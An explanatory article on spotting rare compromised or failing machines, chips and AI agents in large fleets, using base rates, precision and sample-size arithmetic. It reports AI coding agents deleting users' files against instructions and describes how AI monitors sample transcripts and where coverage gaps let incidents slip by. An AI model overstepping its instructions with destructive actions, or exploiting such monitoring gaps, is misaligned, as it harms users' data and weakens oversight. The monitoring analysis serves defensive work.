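# Finding a few compromised or failing machines in a large fleet

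## What a search of a fleet involves

Internet providers, data-centre engineers and AI developers all need to find a few bad machines among very many good ones. For a provider, the bad machine may be a customer's camera. The network company Akamai reported in 2025 that several botnets (groups of hijacked devices under one operator's remote control) had apparently been targeting the Edimax IC-7100 network camera since May 2024, with commands that make it download and run their software. In a data centre, it may be a processor. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes step by step how engineers at Facebook traced a set of missing files to a single core of a single chip, which gave 0 as the whole-number part of 1.1<sup>53</sup> when the right answer is 156. For an AI developer, it may be a coding agent. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that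 in September 2026 a developer told an AI coding agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone, and the agent deleted 48,218 of the originals in under two minutes.

Failures like these are rare in any one fleet. *Large-scale activity of “Dysphoria” botnet targeting IoT devices detected*, a government security notice from Azerbaijan, put one botnet at about 200,000 routers, cameras and similar devices, but those are scattered over the whole world. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes miscomputing processor cores, which it calls "mercurial", as extremely rare, though Google's fleet is large enough for the disruption to be noticeable. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI likewise said that its model deletes users' files extremely rarely and that this should not happen at all. Rarity makes the search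 hard because any test occasionally flags a healthy machine, and there are so many healthy machines that false alarms can easily outnumber real finds.

### Four counts and the rates they give

A fleet is a large set of similar machines, devices or running AI agents that someone runs or watches together. An instance is one member of the fleet, which may be a host (a computer or other device on a network), a processor, a server or a running AI agent. The base rate, π, is the share of instances that are compromised or failing before anyone runs a test.

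The rarity of what is being searched for varies enormously. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1 in 1,000 chips at Google gives wrong results without raising any error, a fault known as silent data corruption. In 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did in one run) for cybersecurity incidents involving its models and found four, or about one per 120 million transcripts.

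An invented fleet with a base rate between these two makes the arithmetic easier to follow. It has 100,000 hosts, of which 20 are infected, so the base rate is 1 in 5,000. A detector examines every host once and either flags it or does not. It flags 95% of the infected hosts, which is its detection rate (other names are recall and true-positive rate). It also flags 1% of the healthy ones, which is its false-positive rate. Every host then falls into one of four cells:

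| | Infected | Healthy | All hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 (real alarms) | about 1,000 (false alarms) | about 1,019 |
| Not flagged | 1 (missed) | about 98,980 | about 98,981 |
| All hosts | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The first column gives the detection rate, 19 out of 20, and the second gives the false-positive rate, about 1,000 out of 99,980. The top row gives precision, the share of alarms that are real, which is 19 out of 1,019, or just under 2%. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) calls precision the "Bayesian detection rate", after Bayes' theorem, which ties it to the base rate. People often confuse precision with the false-positive rate, which is only 1% in this fleet even though 98% of the alarms are false.

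Someone running a real search sees only the right-hand column of this table, 1,019 flagged hosts and 98,981 others. Investigating the flagged hosts will eventually separate the true alarms from the false ones, but nobody investigates 98,981 quiet hosts to find the one the detector missed. Mitra and colleagues repeatedly had this problem with chips. Their tests seemed comprehensive because they were finding fewer and fewer bad chips over time, but further testing then found many more. They therefore treat their count of silently miscomputing chips as a lower bound.

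### Fixing the unit

Each of these rates is a share of some unit, such as log records or events, and whoever runs the search has to choose that unit before quoting a rate. Axelsson calls this the unit of analysis problem. He imagined a small installation whose computers write 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions a day that touch ten records each, and he counted every ten records as one event. The installation then has 100,000 events a day, so a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 produces one false alarm a day. The same rate applied to single records produces ten false alarms a day.

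A detector advertised with "a 1% false-positive rate" could have that rate per host, per host-day or per connection, and the number of false alarms would differ greatly. In the example fleet, the rate is per host, with each host judged once, which gives about 1,000 false alarms in total. If the rate were per host-day, meaning one host watched for one day, the detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms every day. After thirty days, it would have flagged about 26% of all healthy hosts at least once if each day's errors fell on hosts at random, but only the original 1,000 if the same hosts triggered it every day. If the rate were per connection, and each host made 1,000 connections a day, there would be a million false alarms a day.

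A search of AI agents can examine at least three kinds of unit: a completion (one output of the model), an exchange (a completion and the prompt before it), or a transcript (a series of exchanges). Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. Its monitors are AI models that read the records of other AI instances and flag suspicious ones. One monitor reads single completions and another reads exchanges. The choice of unit affects coverage, the share of a fleet's instances or activity that the detector examines. The second monitor read a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the most common kinds of agent took actions. If such a sample is random, a transcript with ten of these exchanges has a 94% chance of having at least one read, but a bad action that appears in only one exchange has just a 25% chance of being read.

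In the example fleet the unit is the host, because a host is what the operator would disconnect.

### Signatures and anomalies

Detectors differ in what they treat as suspicious. Signature detection, in Axelsson's account, searches for behaviour defined in advance as bad. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a particular computer or user, usually after learning what is normal.

A signature would work well for the file deletions by GPT-5.6. According to Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), these usually happen when the model tries to point $HOME, the setting that holds the location of the user's home directory, at a temporary folder and then deletes the real home directory by mistake. A detector can look for those commands. That signature would have missed the agent that deleted 48,218 originals. That agent was cleaning out a test folder containing 614 Windows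 "junctions", which look like folders but point to somewhere else on the disk, and it followed them into the live files. An anomaly detector might have caught it from the number of deletions, but would presumably also flag every agent whose user had asked for a big clean-up.

The early tests that Axelsson reviewed show this trade-off. Lincoln Laboratory tested signature detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, and found that their detection rates fell sharply on new attacks. The anomaly detectors in his review had false-positive rates at least ten times higher than he thought acceptable in a working installation. Those products are long gone, but the reasons for the results still hold. A rule written for a known fault may not match an unknown one, and many unusual machines are healthy. A patient attacker can also train an anomaly detector to treat his activities as normal.

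### Watching and testing

Detectors also differ in where their evidence comes from. Passive monitoring uses what an instance produces during its ordinary work, such as traffic, logs and crash reports. An active test gives the instance a task with a known answer and checks the result.

Passive monitoring fails when a bad instance looks ordinary from outside. The Facebook processor had clean system logs, and health monitoring detected no symptoms. Infected home devices can be nearly as hard to detect. Beckman (2026), in a post to a network operators' mailing list, pointed out that devices in the Aisuru botnet encrypt the lookups behind their control traffic, send attack packets that look like normal traffic, and do not scan the network for new victims. The combined attacks are obvious, but it is difficult to identify which homes are taking part. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes an engineer at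 the network-security company Netscout on outbound floods above 1.5 terabits per second, and reports that they have degraded service for customers whose own devices were not infected.

An active test of a processor is simple in principle, because arithmetic has right answers. Dixit and colleagues run chosen computations across the fleet and compare the results with reference values. But such a test finds only the faults it triggers. The bad core got 1.1<sup>52</sup> right and 1.1<sup>53</sup> wrong, so a test that tried only the first would have passed it. Testing also takes machine time, and some tests require taking the machine out of service. The counterpart for an AI agent would be a staged task with, say, a folder the agent must not touch, where the tester knows what the folder should contain afterwards.

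Google's figures suggest that a fleet needs both active tests and monitoring during normal operation. Mitra and colleagues report that on one server platform, active tests found 12% of the known defective machines before deployment and 29% after it. Watching for crashes and other suspicious signals found 49%, and checks built into important software services found 10%. Each share counts only machines that the earlier methods had missed, so the shares can't be used to rank the methods. However, the active tests had missed 59% of the known defective machines.

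### The steps in order

A search has six steps: set the target, measure the detector, remove benign oddities, combine tests, review, and act.

Setting the target means defining what counts as bad and deciding where to look. The definition alone can change the base rate severalfold. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million at Google have some manufacturing defect that the factory tests missed, compared with the 1,000 per million that silently corrupt data. Narrowing the population also changes the base rate. Sottiaux said that the GPT-5.6 deletions were most common where users had granted full access and switched off the sandbox (an environment that limits what the agent can reach), so a search for more of them should begin with those users. But a narrower search can miss cases. Anthropic's earlier search for incidents missed a set of transcripts in which models had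 internet access, and the company found its fourth incident when it scanned that set.

The next step is to measure how well the detector works, which requires some instances known to be bad. Anthropic took five transcripts that its staff had produced in an exercise imitating misconduct and mixed them into a day of real traffic. The second stage of its monitoring surfaced four of them. With only five transcripts, this gives a very rough estimate of the detection rate.

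The third step deals with benign abnormality, the unusual behaviour of healthy instances, such as a host installing a firmware update or a server starting a new kind of job. Some of what the agent with the junctions did was also legitimate, since about 7,300 of the files it removed were meant to be deleted. Anthropic's second stage filters out common sources of false alarms and discards 95% of what the first stage flags. Filters like this can also discard real finds. In two incidents a Claude model inadvertently mass-deleted jobs on a computing cluster, and the first stage flagged both, but neither reached a human through this route. Anthropic thinks this was probably because the second stage concentrates on high-risk kinds of misconduct. If so, the misses resulted from how the company had set the target.

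Searches that combine tests usually run one that takes few resources on everything, then a more intensive confirmation test on whatever the first one flags. In the search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. A Claude model then read the 9.2 million transcripts that remained. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Google does something similar with processors. If a machine's crashes are concentrated on one core, engineers run long targeted tests on that chip, and in over 70% of such cases the tests confirm that the core silently corrupts data.

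People then have to review what remains. Anthropic's researchers read on the order of 50 agent records a week. At that pace, reviewing the example fleet's 1,019 alarms, of which 19 would be real, would take about twenty weeks. The reviewers' capacity therefore limits how many false alarms the earlier steps can let through.

The last step is to disconnect the host, replace the chip, or restore the files. This does not require a full explanation of the fault. Google removes defective chips promptly and sends fewer than 10% of them back to the manufacturers for detailed analysis. In 36% of those cases, the manufacturer cannot reproduce the problem. But finding the cause can help with the next search. Facebook's engineers reduced 430,000 lines of machine-level code to a 60-line test for their processor fault, ran it on other machines, and found more bad ones.

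## How many alarms are real

In the example fleet, 19 of the 1,019 alarms are real. Anyone who knows the base rate, detection rate and false-positive rate can calculate that share beforehand and decide whether the search is worth running.

### Precision from the base rate

Take a fleet of N instances, of which a share π is bad, and write D for the detection rate and F for the false-positive rate. There are πN bad instances, and the detector flags πDN of them. There are (1 − π)N healthy instances, and it flags (1 − π)FN of those. Precision is the first of these numbers divided by the sum of both, and N cancels out:

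precision = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

This is Bayes' theorem applied to alarms. For the example fleet, π is 1/5,000, D is 0.95 and F is 0.01, so precision is 0.00019 / (0.00019 + 0.009998), or about 1.9%.

The theorem is easier to use in odds form. Before the test, the odds that a host is infected are π to (1 − π), which here is 1 to 4,999. An alarm multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, D/F, which is 95 for this detector. That is strong evidence, but it raises the odds only to 95 to 4,999, or about 1 to 53, so the host is still probably healthy.

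Axelsson gives the example of a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has, and a test that is right 99% of the time for the sick and the healthy alike. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess wrong because they judge by the accuracy of the test and forget how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

### How low the false-positive rate has to be

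Someone planning a search may want to start from the other end, with a precision q that the reviewers could live with, and ask how good the detector has to be. Rearranging the formula gives the highest false-positive rate that still achieves it:

F ≤ Dπ(1 − q) / ((1 − π)q)

In the example fleet, the detector finds 19 infected hosts. For half its alarms to be real, it can raise only 19 false alarms among the 99,980 healthy hosts, which means F is about 1 in 5,300. For nine tenths to be real, it can raise only about two, which means F is about 1 in 47,000.

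The requirement gets much harder as the base rate falls. Below are the highest allowable false-positive rates for the example fleet and for the two real base rates from the previous section, assuming a detection rate of 95% throughout:

| Base rate | A tenth of alarms real | Half real | Nine tenths real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (silently miscomputing chips at Google) | 1 in 117 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 9,500 |
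| 1 in 5,000 (example fleet) | 1 in 585 | 1 in 5,300 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 1 in 120 million (cybersecurity incidents in Anthropic's transcripts) | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 126 million | 1 in 1.1 billion |

A useful rule of thumb is that half the alarms are real when the false-positive rate is about as small as the base rate.

Raising the detection rate hardly improves precision. If the example detector found all 20 infected hosts instead of 19, its precision would rise from 1.87% to 1.96%, and it could gain no more this way because a detection rate can't exceed 100%. The false-positive rate, however, can in principle fall by a factor of ten or a thousand, and just halving it to 0.5% would raise precision to 3.7%. Even a detector that found only half as many infected hosts, but had a tenth of the false-positive rate, would have a precision of 8.7%. It would also miss more than half of the infections,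 so precision can't be the only thing that matters.

### Axelsson's argument

Axelsson's paper made this arithmetic well known in computer security. He imagined an installation with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users, and one security officer who probably had other duties. It produced a million log records a day and faced two attempted intrusions. Axelsson assumed ten records per intrusion, based on an earlier study of intrusion traces in logs, so 20 of the million records came from intrusions, a base rate of 2 in 100,000.

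He then considered a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. With perfect detection, about 66% of alarms would be real, with two real alarms and one false one a day. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% would be real, with an average of 1.4 real alarms and one false one a day.

If an officer could cope with 100 false alarms a day, the detector could have a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Precision would then be about 2% even with perfect detection, and Axelsson thought that by this point nobody would care when the alarm went off. He concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, and that its users should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect. Comparing false alarms with the huge number of harmless events makes almost any detector look good.

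By contrast, when a detector raises no alarm, it is nearly always right, because nearly all events are harmless. Even a detector that never raised an alarm would classify 99.998% of this installation's events correctly, so this accuracy doesn't show that a detector is good.

Axelsson's arithmetic is sound, but he had to guess most of the inputs, including the number of intrusions. Much better data now exist for one site, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has thousands of machines. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues matched 115 million network alerts from four years, 2018 to 2022, with the centre's own reports of 11 successful attacks. By that standard, Axelsson's guess of two intrusions a day for a couple of dozen users was very high. If his installation had suffered 11 intrusions in four years while its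 detector raised one false alarm a day, fewer than 1% of its alarms would have been real.

However, Axelsson was counting attempts, and attempts are common. Yang and colleagues sorted the 14.4 million alerts from the last twenty months of their data by cause. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% and failed attacks for 27%. Another 49% were "benign triggers", alerts that correctly matched their rule but were set off by legitimate activity. The researchers could not explain the remaining 24%. So the precision of these alerts is 0.01% if only a successful attack counts as real, and at least 27% if a failed one does too. A centre that wants to know which of its machines are compromised has to use the lower figure.

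### Per event or per host

Axelsson admitted that he had avoided the question of units, and his result depends on the answer more than it appears to. If the detector judged single records at the same false-positive rate and flagged all 20 intrusive ones, it would raise 20 real alarms and ten false ones a day, so precision would still be 66%. But the 20 real alarms come from only two intrusions. If the false alarms are unrelated to each other, the officer has twelve separate matters to investigate, and two (17%) are real.

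The supercomputing centre had an extreme case of this. In November 2021 an attacker got in through a misconfigured database and used the server to attack other machines. Yang and colleagues linked 1,114 alerts in the last twenty months to three successful attacks, and this one intrusion set off 1,101 of those alerts.

Units matter even more when a detector judges events but the operator has to act on hosts. If the false-positive rate per event is f and a healthy host produces n events a day, the detector has a 1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup> chance of flagging that host at least once in a day, provided that its errors are independent. With 1,000 events per host per day, a detector that raises 1 false alarm per 10,000 events flags 9.5% of healthy hosts every day. In the example fleet, that is about 9,500 healthy hosts against at most 20 infected ones, a precision of 0.2%. To flag only 1% of healthy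 hosts a day, the detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 events. For half the flagged hosts to be infected, it would need a rate of about 1 in 5 million.

Errors are rarely independent. If a few odd hosts cause most of the false alarms, the detector flags fewer hosts than the formula predicts, and the operator can investigate each of them once and adjust the rules. Repeated events also make infected hosts easier to detect. An infected host that produces ten malicious events a day, each with a 30% chance of being caught, has a 97% chance of setting off at least one alarm if those chances are independent. An event detector can therefore work with a mediocre detection rate per event, but it needs an extremely low false-positive rate.

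Security managers tend to count alarms per host per day. For *Are we there yet?* (2023), Dong, Li and colleagues interviewed ten managers at organisations, mostly Chinese, that make or use software for detecting attacks on individual computers. Eight said that they or their customers had a fixed number of analysts, who could check only a limited number of alarms a day. The rate they would accept ranged from 0.001 to 0.1 alarms per host per day. For 100,000 hosts, that is 100 to 10,000 alarms a day. The example detector, run once a day, would raise about 1,000, which is within that range.

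Only two of the ten listed accuracy among their reasons for choosing a product, and these two wanted a precision of at least 0.85 or 0.9. With 19 real finds, a precision of 0.85 allows about three false alarms in the whole example fleet, or 0.0002 alarms per host, counting both real and false ones. Most of the managers were in effect willing to accept nearly all alarms being false, as long as their staff could get through them.

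### How analysts treat mostly false alarms

Staff may not keep doing the job properly if too many alarms are false. Axelsson assumed that an operator could tolerate at most about half the alarms being false. He had no experiments from computer security, so he relied on studies of people running power stations, paper mills, steel mills and large ships. These suggested to him that the 50% limit was, if anything, too high, and that most operators would have lost faith in the device by then.

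*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) tested the idea directly. Participants, recruited mainly through a university's computing mailing lists and security courses, played junior analysts. Each decided whether to pass 50 simulated alarms on to a senior colleague. Each alarm concerned a user who had logged in from two distant cities within an implausibly short time. In one group 25 of the 50 alarms were false, and in the other 43 were, but participants didn't know which group they were in.

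The group with more false alarms took 40% longer. The median precision of its decisions was 0.33, compared with 0.80 in the other group. The share of real alarms that people passed on did not differ significantly between the groups, with medians of 0.86 and 0.83.

Bayes' theorem predicts most or all of the fall in precision, because the second group's pile contained far fewer real alarms. On average, both groups got about three quarters of their decisions right. Those averages imply that the first group wrongly passed on roughly 28% of the false alarms it saw and the second about 23%, so the second group was no worse at rejecting them. An analyst who passed on 78% of real alarms and 28% of false ones in both piles would have a precision of 74% in the first and 31% in the second. The experiment does show that false alarms slow people down, but not that they impair judgement, at least within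 a one-hour session.

It also tested false alarm rates well below those in many real fleets. Layman and Roden cite an earlier experiment by Sawyer and Hancock on spotting malicious emails, in which people missed more of them as they became rarer, but only when 99% of the alarms were false. In the example fleet, 98% of alarms are false, which is much closer to 99% than to 86%.

Professional analysts also make mistakes. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 analysts at one security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches an organisation's network. Each analyst judged six cases from the centre's past alarms. The analysts had their usual tools and half an hour. Of their 72 judgements, 60 were correct, but they gave a sound explanation for only 22 of those 60. Many had apparently gone by intuition. Two of the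 six cases were real. One was a computer trying to contact an attacker's control server, and three of the 12 analysts got it wrong. Over both real cases, the analysts were right 19 times out of 24. If reviewers did equally well on the example fleet's alarms, they would recognise about 15 of the 19 infected hosts. This may be optimistic, because a third of the cases in the exercise were real.

The effect of too many false alarms on the people who handle them is usually called alarm fatigue (or alert fatigue). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the field, measures it partly by the share of alarms on which nobody makes a decision, and lists low base rates among its main causes. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes a well-known case, the 2013 theft of credit-card data from the American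 retailer Target. In its account, Target's new detection tool found the malware and raised an alarm. The company's security team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to the team in Minneapolis, which did nothing.

The 99% in the title of Alahmadi and colleagues' paper comes from one analyst's remark, not a measurement. He said that 99% of his centre's alarms were false and that they still had to look at all of them. The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms. Many of the alarms that interviewees called false were benign triggers. This may explain why an earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues found, to the surprise of academics, that analysts did not think false positives were a big problem.

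Some analysts cope by passing alarms on instead of ignoring them, which leaves someone else to deal with the false ones. Analysts who worked for outside customers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they felt pressure to report anything suspicious, for fear of looking incompetent or incurring fines. One of Layman and Roden's participants described passing on many more alarms than seemed justified, so that no threat would go unnoticed.

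This evidence suggests counting reviewers' time and errors as drawbacks when deciding how readily a detector should raise an alarm, but it doesn't support a sharp limit at 50%.

### Setting the threshold by cost

Many detectors give each instance a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and real finds. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) noted that someone who knew how the measurements were distributed with and without an attack could choose the best threshold. The choice also depends on how harmful false alarms and missed detections are.

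Let c<sub>F</sub> be the cost of a false alarm, such as half an hour of an analyst's time, and c<sub>M</sub> the cost of a miss, meaning the extra damage from leaving a bad instance running. If an instance with a certain score has a probability p of being bad, flagging it wastes (1 − p)c<sub>F</sub> on average, and ignoring it loses p·c<sub>M</sub>. Flagging is the cheaper choice when the odds, p/(1 − p), are greater than c<sub>F</sub>/c<sub>M</sub>. By Bayes' theorem, those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the score, which is how many times more often bad instances get this score than healthy ones do. The rule is therefore to flag an instance when

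likelihood ratio of its score > (c<sub>F</sub> / c<sub>M</sub>) × (1 − π) / π

In the example fleet, (1 − π)/π is 4,999. If a miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, any host whose score has a likelihood ratio above 5 is worth flagging. If a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the ratio has to be above 50. If the two errors are equally bad, the ratio has to be about 5,000, and evidence is rarely that strong.

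The rule applies to the weakest alarm the detector raises, which can be much less likely to be real than overall precision suggests. Suppose a lower threshold would let the example detector catch the twentieth infected host but raise its false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. Overall precision would drop from 1.9% to 0.7%. The change would catch one more infected host and add 2,000 false alarms, so it is worth making only if missing that host would do more harm than handling those alarms.

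In practice, nobody knows these quantities precisely. An operator who believes infections are ten times rarer than they are will set the threshold ten times too high. Still, basing the threshold on even a rough cost ratio is better than picking one because the resulting precision looks respectable.

### Reviewing a fixed number

If reviewers don't have time for every alarm worth reviewing, they can rank the alarms by how likely each is to be real and work down the list until they run out of time, which makes the point where they stop the threshold.

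Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a simple version of this. They scored every alert on five criteria: the severity the rule's author assigned, how many alerts the same host raised around that time, how many different rules those alerts came from, how rare the alert was, and whether it recurred at regular intervals. They combined the scores with weights taken from other datasets, to avoid tuning the ranking on the test data.

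In the hardest dataset, 44 alerts were real and 9,142 were false. The top tenth of the ranking contained 43 of the 44 real alerts. Sorting by severity alone would have put an average of only 28.6 in the top tenth. The number of different rules a host had set off was the most useful single clue. Rarity, the idea behind much anomaly detection, did not do significantly better than chance on its own.

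This saves a lot of work, but analysts would still read 919 alerts to find 43 real ones, a precision of 4.7%, up from 0.5% in the full list. The result may also overstate how well the method works, since seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, although the method did about as well on the one dataset from a real company. An attacker who knows about the ranking can spread out the steps of an attack so that fewer alerts fall close together, though Uetz and colleagues note that a single step often sets off several rules at once.

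Ranking also leaves the rules that cause the false alarms unchanged. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) repeats the criticism that machine-learning tools for processing alerts are "end of pipe" solutions. Tightening the rules is risky too, because an exception that suppresses a false alarm can later suppress a real one. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), such exceptions accumulate in collections of detection rules and stay there.

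A fixed quota works badly when the number of bad instances changes. On a quiet day reviewers check alarms that fail the cost rule, and during an outbreak they stop before reaching other alarms worth checking. If many alarms below the stopping point still pass the cost rule, extra reviewers would save more than they cost.

### Cheap responses to doubtful alarms

Low precision matters much less if acting on a false alarm costs almost nothing. For example, an operator could restart a flagged machine, restore its software from a clean copy, or disconnect it from the network for ten minutes while an automatic check runs. Under the cost rule, if a miss costs as much as 1,000 such actions, acting is justified even when only one alarm in 1,000 is real.

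Isolating each of the roughly 1,000 healthy hosts flagged in the example fleet for ten minutes would lose about 170 hours of machine time. Investigating all 1,019 alarms by hand, at half an hour each, would take about 510 hours. The comparison holds only if the response works and does no harm. A restart doesn't remove an infection that can survive it, and when it does remove one, it may also erase the evidence. Isolating a thousand machines at once could cause an outage worse than the infection, so the operator would have to stagger them.

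The supercomputing centre used a response of this kind from 2020, when a special router began temporarily blocking the network addresses behind certain alerts. In the last twenty months of Yang and colleagues' data, the router handled 44.9% of alerts without human involvement, which still left the analysts almost 14,000 a day. About two fifths of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. The most persistent apparent attacker, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the blocking.

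Temporarily blocking an outside address does little harm if the address is legitimate. Many security teams are warier of automatic actions on their own systems. Target's tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but the company's security staff had turned that function off. Alahmadi and colleagues say this was not unusual, because most security centres distrust their tools' alarms and avoid automatic decisions that might interrupt the business.

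## Measuring a detector when failures are rare

The example assumed a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The operator of a real fleet has to measure both, which is hard when infections are rare. There are few known infections to test the detector on, and a useful false-positive rate is so low that measuring it takes a very large number of clean hosts.

### Why accuracy misleads

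Accuracy is the share of all instances that a detector classifies correctly. It is 99.0% for the example detector and 99.98% for one that flags nothing, so by this measure the operator would do better with no detector.

Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, objects that accuracy gives the same credit for passing a harmless event as for catching an attack, though passing a harmless event is worth nothing to the defender and harmless events vastly outnumber attacks. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of the data behind intrusion detectors for industrial control systems, found that researchers still report accuracy on data where attacks are a small minority. Experiments in *Evaluating MCC for Low-Frequency Cyberattack Detection in Imbalanced Intrusion Detection Data* (2025) showed that accuracy consistently made detectors look better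 on rare attacks than they were.

Testing on equal numbers of good and bad instances stops a detector that flags nothing from looking good, but it overstates precision when bad instances are rare in the fleet. In a test on 1,000 infected and 1,000 healthy hosts, the example detector would flag 950 infected hosts and 10 healthy ones. Its precision would be 99% in that test, compared with only 1.9% in the fleet.

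Accuracy on a balanced test also doesn't show which kind of error the detector makes. MCP-Guard, a system that protects AI agents from malicious instructions hidden in what they read, includes a detector that was 96.01% accurate on a balanced set of 5,258 samples. That means about 210 errors. The false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero, if all of them were misses, to about 8%, if all were false alarms. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) compared six such defences and found a usable false-positive rate for only three, which did not include MCP-Guard.

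### Converting precision to the fleet's base rate

A precision figure from a test set is still useful if the tester also says what share of the set was bad. The odds form of Bayes' theorem converts it:

odds that an alarm is real in the fleet = odds that an alarm is real in the test × (odds of infection in the fleet / odds of infection in the test)

In the balanced test, 950 alarms were real and 10 were false, so the odds that an alarm was real were 95 to 1. The odds of infection were 1 to 1 in the test but are 1 to 4,999 in the fleet. The odds that an alarm is real therefore fall to 95 to 4,999, which is again a precision of 1.9%.

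The conversion assumes that the detection rate and the false-positive rate are the same in the test and in the fleet. This is often false, but it's a weaker assumption than that precision is the same in both. Berlin (2026) points out in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* that the false-positive rate depends only on harmless instances, which are plentiful and change slowly, whereas precision also depends on how many attacks there are. He therefore rescales a detector's scores so that a given score always corresponds to the same false-positive rate. For example, a score of 0.5 means that 1 in 1,000 harmless instances would score at least as high, and it still means this after developers retrain the detector.

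### How many clean hosts a test needs

Suppose a tester runs a detector on n clean hosts and it flags none of them. If the detector's false-positive rate is F and its errors are independent, the chance of this is (1 − F)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−nF</sup> when F is small. That chance drops below 5% once nF exceeds about 3, so the tester can be 95% confident that F is below about 3/n. This result is known as the rule of three.

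*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests of whether AI models produce harmful outputs. The largest test it reviewed had 2,100 prompts. A model that gave no harmful outputs in that test could still give them on up to about 1 in 700 prompts.

In the example fleet, half the alarms are real when the false-alarm rate is 1 in 5,300. To show that a detector meets this limit, a tester must run it on about 16,000 clean hosts with no false alarms, or about 25,000 with one. Measuring the rate itself takes far more hosts. Berlin's planning rule is that estimating a false-alarm rate F to within a quarter of its true value takes about 64/F clean instances.

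| False-positive rate | Clean hosts needed with no false alarms | Clean hosts needed with one false alarm | Clean hosts needed to measure it to within a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | about 470 | 6,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,700 | 64,000 |
| 1 in 5,300 (half of alarms real) | about 16,000 | about 25,000 | about 340,000 |
| 1 in 47,000 (nine tenths real) | about 141,000 | about 223,000 | about 3 million |

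This operator can't run the test in the last row because its whole fleet has only 100,000 hosts. A detector that only just meets the requirement will probably fail the test. Even one with half the permitted false-positive rate has only a 22% chance of producing no false alarms on 16,000 clean hosts.

Berlin's test shows that even a large sample can give an imprecise estimate. He aimed for a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000 on credit-card transactions, and 13 of 139,315 legitimate transactions scored above the threshold. That rate, 0.93 in 10,000, is close to the target, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5 to 1.6 in 10,000.

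All these numbers depend on the observations being independent. Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning*, warn that records from the same host or session are related, so a large set of records may contain much less evidence than its size suggests. A tester could collect 16,000 host-days by watching 533 clean hosts for thirty days. But if false alarms come from a few odd machines that trigger the detector every day, the effective sample size is 533, and the rule of three gives a limit of only 1 in 178.

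The rule also requires that the tester not change the detector once the test has begun. Fernández-Barrios and colleagues describe a detector that raised two false alarms on 442 harmless cases. Its developers had made adjustments after looking at the test results, so the paper treats any confidence limit for it as hypothetical. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* warns about a common version of this mistake, in which researchers choose the alarm threshold using the same data on which they report results.

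### How many known infections a test needs

Estimating the detection rate takes a much smaller sample, but infected hosts are harder to find. If a detector catches 19 of 20 known infections, its estimated detection rate is 95%. The 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval, computed directly from the binomial distribution, runs from about 75% to 99.9%. If the detector caught 95 of 100, the interval would run from 89% to 98%.

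This uncertainty hardly affects precision, but it matters a lot to an operator who wants to know how many infections remain. A detector that catches 75% of infected hosts misses five of the 20, while one that catches 99.9% probably misses none.

Real tests often have even fewer positive cases. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), AI models read records of AI agents taking tests and looked for flaws in the tests themselves. One of these models caught nine of the ten known cases in which a required tool had failed. The estimated detection rate was 74%, with a confidence interval from 42% to 100%. (It is below 90% presumably because the researchers weighted the cases to correct for how they had chosen records to check.)

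### Errors in published tests

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences for ten common mistakes. Two reviewers read each paper, and a third helped settle disagreements. Every paper had at least three of the mistakes. The most common was sampling bias, where the data don't represent the real problem. It was at least partly present in 90% of the papers. More than half used performance measures that were at least partly unsuitable.

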